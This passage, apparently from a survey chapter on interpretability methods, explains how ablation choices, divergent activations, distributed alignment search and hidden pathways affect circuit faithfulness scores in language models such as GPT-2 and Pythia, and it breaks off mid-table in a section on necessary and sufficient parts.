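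To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it, and also the circuit's own heads at token positions where they were supposed to play no part. ERASER's sufficiency score applies the same idea to words. Zero ablation had given noisy results, so they replaced the heads' outputs with their means over a second set of prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Means over the original prompts would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which is most of what the model needs to find the answer. They also averaged within each template to preserve each position's grammatical role, so an ablated head's output can still encode that a name belongs at a position, but not which name.

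The faithfulness score is the share of the logit difference that survives:

$$\text{recovered logit difference} = 100\% \times \frac{F_{\text{right}} - F_{\text{wrong}}}{M_{\text{right}} - M_{\text{wrong}}}$$

$M$ stands for the full model's scores for the right and wrong names, and $F$ for the scores when only the circuit is intact. The circuit alone had an average logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. A negative difference would mean that the circuit preferred the wrong name.

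Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running during this test. GPT-2 can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 87% measures the 26 heads together with every MLP in the model.

### Six choices in one test

A score of 87% looks like a property of the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much it also depends on the test. They list six choices that a researcher has to make:

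| Choice | Options | Indirect object test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, mean or resample | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only those that the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a run on an altered prompt | Damage |
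| Where to intervene | Inside the circuit or outside it | Outside |

Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

A node is a part of the model, such as a head, and an edge is the connection from one part to a later one. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the input to any head is the sum of what all earlier parts added. Ablating a node changes its contribution to every later part, while ablating an edge changes it for only one. Tracing whole paths from input to output is more precise, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues left it out.

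The direction also affects what the test can detect. A researcher can either damage everything outside the circuit in a normal run, or run the altered prompt and restore the normal activations inside the circuit. Both procedures check whether the circuit is enough to produce the answer, but in the second, the restored information can also travel along connections outside the circuit.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the specified token positions, which is the closest match to the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone gave the right name a larger advantage than the whole model did. A score above 100% is still a mismatch with the whole model. Either the parts outside the circuit normally reduce that advantage or the ablation itself increased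 it, and the proposed circuit explains neither.

Replacing activations with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with means, although the difference was not statistically significant for edges. Ablating without regard to token position also lowered the score. Scores were higher when each mean was computed over more prompts.

The order of averaging can matter as much as the ablation. Suppose there are only two prompts:

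| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.0 | |

Dividing the averages gives 2.0/2.25, or 89%, while averaging the percentages gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, whereas Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages and got substantially higher scores. Some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model gives the two names almost equal probability, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. Even without these extremes, the scores varied widely, so the circuit matched GPT-2 on average but not on many individual prompts.

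A circuit for recalling athletes' sports shows why resampling can be harsher than averaging. The model, Pythia-2.8B, had to say whether a player's sport was football, basketball or baseball. With mean ablation of the whole model, it was right about a third of the time, which is chance accuracy. With resampling it was never right, because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about a player of a different sport, so they removed the right answer and supplied a wrong one. The circuit's own accuracy under resampling was also 0%. Miller and colleagues don't count this against the researchers who proposed the circuit, since those researchers only wanted to find where in the model the recall takes place.

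### When the ablation decides which circuit is correct

Disagreement between scores would matter less if we could show that one of them picks out the true circuit. Miller and colleagues looked into this using Tracr, which turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. We know exactly how such a model works because we can read its program.

At each position in a sequence of letters, the X-Proportion model outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4, 2/5. Only one MLP and one attention head contribute to the output. The MLP marks each "x", and the head averages the marks over the current and earlier positions. To do this, the head uses each letter's position, which it gets from the input through a direct edge. The model uses nothing else from this edge.

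Does the edge belong to the circuit?

- With zero ablation, it does. The zeros wipe out the position information, the head can no longer tell which letters come earlier, and the output is wrong.
- With resampling, it doesn't. The replacement comes from another sequence, such as "z, w, w, y, x", but the third letter is still in third place. The edge delivers the same positions as before, and the output doesn't change.

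Conmy and colleagues used this model in 2023 to grade three programs that search for circuits automatically. They scored the programs against the edges that matter under zero ablation, but all three searched with resampling or an approximation to it, and none fully recovered those edges. Miller and colleagues instead scored them against the edges that matter under resampling, and made all three programs work on edges. Each then recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

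Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation is part of defining the task. They recommend zero ablation for a circuit that includes whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all, and mean ablation for one that only selects the right name, given that a name comes next. Similarly, changing the baseline in integrated gradients changes what its scores explain.

The argument is convincing where the choice is between keeping and destroying constant information, but it doesn't cover all the results. The order of dividing and averaging and the number of prompts used to compute a mean have no bearing on what GPT-2 is doing. These are statistical choices, and some are worse than others. It is also doubtful that zero ablation isolates the wider task in a trained model. In X-Proportion, the position information is the only useful thing the zeros remove, but zeroing more than a hundred heads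 at once in GPT-2 may disrupt later layers in ways that have little to do with deciding to produce a name.

### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson tried to separate these effects. They start by asking how well the model could do on a task without a given part. An ablation can hurt the model in two ways, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that the model needed, and only this harm shows how important the part is. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt like a different one or clashes with the other activations in a way that never came up in training.

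Their optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x), M(x))\right]$$

Here $M_a(x)$ is the model's output when the activation has the value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far this is from the normal output $M(x)$. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

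No replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower average loss than the best constant. Suppose a head has three possible outputs, all equally common, and fixing it at each one gives average losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Resampling picks among the three at random, so its average loss is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for fixing the head at the first output. Neither replacement carries information about the prompt, so the extra 0.3 from resampling must come from misleading information.

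Li and Janson measured the damage from ablating each head and MLP in GPT-2 on the indirect object task. The table compares other methods with optimal ablation. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the heads and MLPs agrees with the ranking from counterfactual ablation. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best of the older methods where suitable pairs of prompts exist.

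| Ablation | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median part) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical part, two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation were avoidable.

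Optimal ablation's main practical advantage is that it needs no paired prompts. Counterfactual ablation works well when two prompts match token for token except in the relevant detail, but someone has to construct such pairs for every new task. Optimal ablation also separated important layers from apparently unimportant ones more clearly in the experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Li and Janson hid the subject, restored the output of a few layers at a time, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. When they hid the subject with noise, the best group of five attention layers restored 20.2% at the last token, and a range of apparently unimportant layers restored 7.0% on average. With optimal ablation, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%.

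Optimal ablation makes small circuits look much more adequate. With 1,000 edges intact, the best indirect object circuit under optimal ablation had 62% less loss than the best one under mean ablation, and 88% less than the best one under resampling. Under optimal ablation, no circuit of the same size as the one Wang and colleagues worked out by hand had a loss more than 29% lower. Under the other ablations, automatic searches found smaller circuits with about 85% less loss than the manual one. Li and Janson take this as support for their method, because careful manual work should have found the important parts. But this assumes that the manual circuit is right, which a faithfulness score is supposed to test.

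A fitted constant may also make a mechanism seem unimportant when the model normally relies on it. Since $a^*$ comes from prompts for a single task, it can supply whatever all their answers have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, in place of the mechanism that normally does so. Li and Janson acknowledge a related risk, that the constant may bring out a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity, but GPT-2's backup heads are spare mechanisms for this very task.

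### A deletion curve for circuits

Scores for a single circuit also depend on its size, since a circuit that contains the whole model is perfectly faithful. Image researchers had handled this problem by removing pixels step by step and measuring the area under the resulting curve. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses a similar curve for circuits. A method ranks the model's edges, and the benchmark tests circuits made of the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%, with counterfactual ablation of everything else. Because the circuits start small and grow, this is closer to the insertion test than to the deletion test.

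At each size, the faithfulness of the circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N$ is the full model, $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated, and $m$ is the difference between the scores for the original prompt's answer and the counterfactual prompt's answer. Subtracting the value for the empty circuit means that a circuit gets no credit for what the model does with everything ablated. If the full model's difference is 4, the circuit's is 3 and the empty circuit's is 1, the circuit recovers 2 of the 3 points at stake, or 67%, while the plain ratio would be 75%.

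Mueller and colleagues then compute two areas, with $k$ as the share of edges in the circuit:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task well, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when they behave like the full model. A circuit with $f = 1.2$ raises CPR, but it adds as much to CMD as one with $f = 0.8$. A score above 100% is therefore a good result when the goal is to find parts that help with the task, but a bad one when the goal is to explain the model.

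Two methods can differ a good deal on small circuits and still get similar area scores. The horizontal axis is the share of edges, so circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges take up only a tenth of its width.

The benchmark covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It compares several ways of ranking the edges. Exact patching replaces one edge at a time and records the effect. Attribution patching estimates these effects with gradients, and a refined version borrows from integrated gradients by combining gradients from several points between the two prompts. Uniform gradient sampling, from Li and Janson, learns which edges to keep. Information flow routes compare the vectors that parts write and read, without any intervention. The table gives CMD, where lower is better,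 for the three combinations on which Mueller and colleagues could run every method:

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching, mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Attribution patching, optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
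| Attribution patching with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The version with integrated gradients did best on average over both scores. So a saliency-era technique that was used on pixels is now one of the better ways to find circuits when applied to the connections inside a model.

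Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5, although it measures the effects that attribution patching only estimates. One reason may be that it is slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. The other is that it ablates edges one at a time, while the benchmark ablates thousands together. If two edges carry the same information, removing either one alone has little effect, but removing both has a large one. Scoring edges one at a time assumes that their effects are independent, which is the linearity assumption Jacovi and Goldberg had found behind heatmaps.

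Methods that searched with counterfactual ablation beat those that used means or optimal constants, as Mueller and colleagues expected, because the benchmark also tests with counterfactual ablation. LIME, which hides words to produce its explanations, has the same advantage in tests that hide words. The result is weak evidence against optimal ablation in particular, because Mueller and colleagues learned the constants separately and reused them. Li and Janson recommend learning them together with the circuit, but that was not feasible for the benchmark. Using one fixed ablation makes the methods comparable, but their rankings might change under a different one.

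### Zero ablation in larger models

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the same circuits under three ablations in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a study of whether language models copy rare and common words differently. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. The words came from four frequency bands, plus a mixed set. They used an automatic search with resampling to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

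Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits they found for different bands are versions of one mechanism. In the largest model, circuits for different bands shared on average 37% of their combined edges, but circuits from repeated searches within one band shared only 39%. In the four larger models, a circuit's accuracy was only two or three percentage points lower on other bands than on its own.

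Changing the ablation had a much larger effect than changing the words. These are the circuits' accuracies in the three largest models, with approximate figures for mean ablation:

| Model | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 96% | 36% | Below 0.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 93% | 43% | Below 0.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 88% | 14% | Below 0.4% |

Across all five models, accuracy under mean ablation ranged from 14% to 68%. Resampling has an advantage because it was also used to find the circuits. But a researcher using zero ablation would have rejected every circuit in the larger models, including those that do the task almost perfectly under resampling. These circuits contain only about 3% to 9% of the model's edges, so zero ablation sets everything that flows along the rest to zero. Bayat Makou and colleagues think this pushes the activations far outside their normal range.

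Ablating fewer edges made zero ablation much less destructive. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge from each part of the circuit, accuracy in these three models was between 35% and 90%. Testing edges instead of nodes had raised the score for the indirect object circuit, but the stricter edge test lowered it here, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

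The choice of ablation also affects how to interpret the small advantage that circuits had on their own band. It was statistically significant in all five models under resampling, but not under mean ablation, and it almost vanished under zero ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore attribute it to resampling. The evidence for this is weak in the larger models. Their accuracy under zero ablation was below 0.4%, too low for a difference to appear. Under mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models was about 5 to 7 percentage points, compared with 2 to 3 under resampling, so the lack of statistical significance does not prove that the advantage had disappeared.

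## Interventions that push a model outside its normal states

Bayat Makou and colleagues suspected that zero ablation had pushed activations far outside their normal range. The natural distribution of activations covers the values they take on ordinary inputs, how often each value occurs, and which values occur together. An intervention that pushes activations outside this distribution still changes the output, but the change may only show how the model behaves in a state that no input produces.

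In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call a departure from a model's normal states "divergence". They examined how common it is and when it undermines a conclusion drawn from an intervention.

### Mixing two normal activations

Values copied from real runs can still combine into an abnormal activation. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and its natural values for one kind of input fill a circle of radius $r$. Measured from the centre, the points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on the edge. A researcher who copies the first number from one point and keeps the second number of the other gets $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

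$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41r$$

Each number is normal by itself, but the pair lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that this can happen with every convex shape (one without dents or holes) except a box whose sides run parallel to the axes. In such a box, each number can take any value in its range regardless of the others.

The proof guarantees that some swaps produce states outside the model's normal ones, but it doesn't establish how many do or how far outside they are. It concerns swaps of part of an activation. A whole activation copied from another run is natural because the model produced it, although it may be inconsistent with the rest of the run it is copied into.

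### Distributed alignment search

Researchers often want to swap only part of an activation, because a model rarely stores one piece of information in one neuron. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network has to decide whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. It computes

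$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20° - x_2\sin 20° \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20° + x_2\cos 20°$$

and answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. Suppose a researcher thinks that $h_1$ stores the first input. Copying $h_1$ from the run on $(1, 1)$ into the run on $(0, 1)$ should then turn the answer to "true". But the sum is only $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the answer stays "false". The network does keep the two inputs apart, but along directions rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the activation back, swaps the first number and undoes the rotation, the answer is "true".

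Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the rotation by gradient descent. The researcher first specifies an algorithm that the network might be using, such as "store each input, then combine them". Training then adjusts the rotation, with the network's weights frozen, so that swapping the chosen directions between two runs produces the answer the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

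In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended the method to learn how many directions to swap, and called it Boundless DAS. They applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the task of saying whether a price lay between two bounds. Algorithms that check the price against one or both bounds reached an accuracy at least as high as Alpaca's own 85% on the task. Two other algorithms, one of which compares the price with the midpoint of the bounds, peaked at about 72%, compared with about 60% for a random rotation.

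The rotation in that experiment had 16.8 million trainable parameters, and training rewarded it only for producing the right output. This objective does not require the swapped activation to stay close to those that Alpaca normally produces.

### How far common methods move activations

Grant and colleagues measured divergence for mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions, and Boundless DAS on the price task. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations for two conditions, to turn one condition into the other. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers often put its approximate reconstruction back into the model. The mean-difference and SAE experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

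Grant and colleagues' main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. They add that this alone doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, measured how much SAE reconstructions differ from real activations. They used the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two sets. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the distance was 1.99 between SAE reconstructions and real activations, and 0.22 between two samples of real activations. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the corresponding distances were 6.91 and 2.60.

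### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless to a claim about the model's behaviour if the later layers ignore it. It is pernicious if it wakes a pathway that normal inputs never use, and this pathway then affects the output. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which a pathway of this kind produces the expected answer. Its input is an activation of four numbers, which it passes to three units:

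$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)$$

$$u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network answers A if the three units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The difference between the class averages is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and mean-difference patching adds this to a B activation to turn it into an A:

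| Activation | $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A, second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, first | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B, second | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after patching | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after patching | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
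| First A plus (2, 0, 5, −3) | 3, 0, 6, −3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches give the expected answer, so we cannot tell them apart from their answers alone. The first works entirely through $u_3$, which is inactive in every natural activation, so its success is not evidence of how the network normally recognises an A. The second works through $u_1$, which is also active in natural A activations.

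The last row shows harmless divergence. The activation is far from every natural one, but the added vector lies in the null space of the weights. This means the weights map the vector to zero, so all three units are unchanged.

A patch can also have effects that the experiment doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, and a signal from the context. In the first patched activation, $u_3$ already contributes to C, so the answer changes to C once the signal exceeds 0.75. With natural activations, that threshold is at least 1.25. A researcher who tested only contexts with a weak signal would conclude that the patch only changes the answer from B to A.

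Whether a divergence from a model's normal states is a problem depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to steer the model towards A may not care which unit causes the change.

### The subspace patching illusion

Two years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had described how a search such as DAS can find a hidden pathway of this kind. To patch a single direction $v$ of length 1 from prompt A into prompt B, the researcher changes B's activation only along $v$:

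$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v$$

The patch can change the answer only if the two prompts differ along $v$ and the later layers respond to $v$. Makelov and colleagues point out that $v$ can get these two properties from two unrelated directions:

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\right)$$

The disconnected direction differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers. The dormant direction could change the output, but its value is the same on both prompts, so patching either direction alone doesn't change the output. Patching their sum moves the activation by an amount that depends on the difference along the disconnected direction, and part of that movement is along the dormant direction, where it can change the output.

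In one toy example, a network turns an input $x$ into three neurons, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is $0h_1 + 2h_2 + 1h_3$, which equals $x$. The input reaches the output only through $h_3$. If a researcher patches the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$, the neurons change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input normally reached the output through $h_1$ and $h_2$.

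Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object task. The S-inhibition heads send the name mover heads a signal indicating whether the name to avoid came first or second in the sentence. An MLP lies between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. Like all of GPT-2 small's MLPs, it has 3,072 neurons and writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its directions are disconnected.

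Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it that encode the position of the name. The table shows the percentage of the normal logit difference that each patch removed. On average, the two names have equal logits at 100%, and the wrong name has the higher logit above that.

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
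| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three patches have similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect disappears with the disconnected part, and copying the whole activation makes GPT-2 slightly more confident of the right name. (For the residual stream, where no direction is strictly disconnected, they removed the part that the name movers don't read.)

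Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating parts of a model. They found one even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. On factual recall in the larger GPT-2-XL, patching a single direction could make the model output Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but not after they removed the direction's disconnected part. This may explain why researchers could edit a fact by changing the weights of layers that didn't seem to store it. The edit can activate a dormant pathway in almost any layer, so its success doesn't show where the fact is stored.

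### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended DAS, which several of them had helped to develop. They applied the test of removing the disconnected part to $h_3$, the neuron that actually carries the signal in the toy network. The output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a connected part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching all of $h_3$ changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching only the connected part changes it to 1.8, a fifth of the effect, so the test rejects the correct answer as well.

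Wu and colleagues agree that the geometry Makelov and colleagues describe will be common, because natural activations vary along whatever directions the earlier layers write to, and these can overlap with directions that have no effect on later layers. They regard this as a fact about how networks represent things and reject the word "illusion".

The reply to Makelov and colleagues also questions the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction made the model switch names in only 4.2% of cases, which the reply treats as a failure to find anything. In the reply's own replication, a direction in the residual stream reached about 70%. A patch can also change the logit difference substantially without changing the model's answer. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection,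 and argued that several parts of GPT-2 carry the same signal, so one part that reliably shifts half the difference matters. On factual recall, the reply objects that DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts and was tested on the same pair, so a direction that only returns the other prompt's answer would pass.

The reply shows that removing the disconnected part isn't enough to settle the matter, but it addresses the table's second comparison less well. In the toy network, copying all three neurons changes the output to 5, just as patching $h_3$ does. In GPT-2, copying the whole MLP activation has almost no effect, although copying one direction within it seems to have a large effect. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel out, but they find this unlikely because the same kind of direction turned up with random weights.

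### Planting silent pathways

Neither side could be certain which mechanism a patch in GPT-2 had used. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway has 24 units. Each unit measures the value along one direction in the input to a later MLP, and switches on only when that value exceeds the highest value on any of the test prompts, plus a margin. The pathways are therefore inactive in normal runs, but an intervention can activate them.

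In one task, the models chose "is" or "are" after a phrase like "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other, they chose "he" or "she" after one like "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions on the residual stream, including whole-activation patches, mean-difference patches and several versions of DAS. They call an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the intended answer only when the planted pathway is on.

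They then tested which measures could pick out these cases among all the successful interventions. They scored each measure by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect measure gives 1. An AUROC below 0.5 means the measure tends to give genuine successes the higher values.

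The obvious measure is the distance between the altered activation and the nearest natural ones. On the gender task, two versions of this measure had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, below chance for every model and every kind of pathway. On the other task, their AUROCs never exceeded 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking shift change the decision, while genuine successes often need a larger shift.

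Their own test looks at what happens after the intervention. It runs the model again and forces every later MLP neuron to stay within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. The hidden-pathway contribution is the part of the decision that disappears:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max(0,\; \text{margin} - \text{margin after clamping})}{\text{typical natural margin}}$$

The margin is the logit difference in favour of the answer the intervention produced. If this margin falls from 5 to 1 and the typical margin is 4, the contribution is 1.

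This test had AUROCs between 0.82 and 1.00 for three kinds of pathway: new silent units, a takeover of one existing neuron, and a signal spread over 64 neurons. Liu and Chen treat these mainly as sanity checks, because all three push individual neurons out of their normal range, which is exactly what the test looks for. In the fourth kind, they spread the signal over 128 neurons and kept each neuron within its range, so that only the combination was abnormal. The results on the gender task show the difference:

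| Model | Distance, 64 neurons | Clamping, 64 neurons | Clamping, in range | Projection and clamping, in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The last column is for a variant that first moves each later layer's activation towards similar natural activations. This variant helps on the two Pythia models, but no measure was reliable for Qwen on this task. The circle has the same problem, since both numbers in $(r, r)$ are within their normal ranges.

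Liu and Chen also found that DAS often works through hidden pathways. When they trained it on models with pathways of the first three kinds, the pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task. For verbs, the share ranged from under 1% to 76%, depending on the model and the pathway. When they barred DAS from the 32 directions along which activations vary most and from the direction it had found in the unmodified model, it still succeeded on 12% to 26% of examples in GPT-2's gender task, always mainly through the planted pathway. Interchange intervention accuracy counts all of these as successes.

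### Rates in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how often real models contain similar pathways. Liu and Chen therefore ran the clamping test on the four models, with no planted pathways, and added the indirect object task for all but Pythia-1.4B. For ordinary patching, mean-difference patching and DAS, at most 0.8% of successful interventions on any model and task had a contribution above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical margin.

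Results for the restricted form of DAS differed between models. In Pythia-6.9B, when barred from the usual DAS direction and only one main direction, it had 2,232 successes across three tasks, and none exceeded the threshold. This fits the view that the genuine signal extends beyond a few main directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task exceeded the threshold, as did 10 of 71 on the gender task. Liu and Chen call these cases only candidates for wrong-mechanism successes, because later layers may react to the clamping itself.

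The low rates are reassuring about pathways that drive single neurons out of range, since the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes of this kind that Liu and Chen had planted. But it caught at most 2.6% of the planted successes that stayed in range. The experiment also doesn't settle the dispute about MLPs, because all its interventions were on the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as the safer place to use DAS.

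### Comparison with strange inputs

The output may change because the altered activation is unlike the model's normal activations, as with images that have missing pixels. But such an activation can also produce exactly the answer the researcher predicted.

There was already some evidence of this problem from work on text. Hase and colleagues' search for important words had scored better on models that responded erratically to incomplete texts. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a far more powerful search, and it is also optimized only for its effect on the model's output.

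Researchers made masked inputs familiar to the model by training it on masked texts. Training a model to expect altered activations would change the mechanism under study, so Grant and colleagues constrained the intervention instead. They added a penalty to DAS for moving away from natural activations that have the intended properties. On the price task, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. Liu and Chen penalised unusual activity in the later layers. On GPT-2's gender task, this cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on a planted pathway from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the genuine directions, nearly all of its remaining successes still used the planted pathway.

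In image editing, a diffusion model trained to turn noise into realistic pictures can make a crudely edited picture look natural. Luo and colleagues applied this idea to language models by training a diffusion model on a billion activations from one. After steering an activation, they add noise and let the diffusion model remove it, which brings the activation back towards the natural ones. The steered model then writes more fluently at the same steering strength. However, the repair may not restore the model's normal mechanism, since Liu and Chen's distance results suggest that an activation can look natural without that mechanism being restored.

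Those results also weaken a common defence of patching experiments, which is that the altered activations stay close to the originals. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports cosine similarities above 0.99 between the two, and similar lengths. In a more useful control, patching one token position restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next position, with about the same divergence, restored none. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compares its steering direction with random directions of the same length. Both controls make general disruption an unlikely explanation for the effects, but neither would expose a hidden pathway that responds only to the chosen position or direction.

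## Necessary parts, sufficient parts and backups

A part of an input or a network is necessary for an output if removing only that part changes the output. It is sufficient if keeping only that part preserves the output. ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores apply these ideas to words, and circuit researchers apply them to attention heads and MLPs. Researchers often use the results to measure a part's importance, meaning how much it contributed when the model ran normally, but this fails when two parts can do the same job.

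### When either word is enough

Suppose a classifier labels a review "positive" if it contains "superb" or "brilliant", and the review is "A superb cast and a brilliant script". Deleting "superb" changes nothing, because "brilliant" is still there. Deleting only "brilliant" changes nothing either, so a test that deletes one word at a time gives both words a score of zero. Deleting both flips the label. The table compares this classifier with one that requires both words, counting "positive" as 1 and anything else as 0:

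| | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
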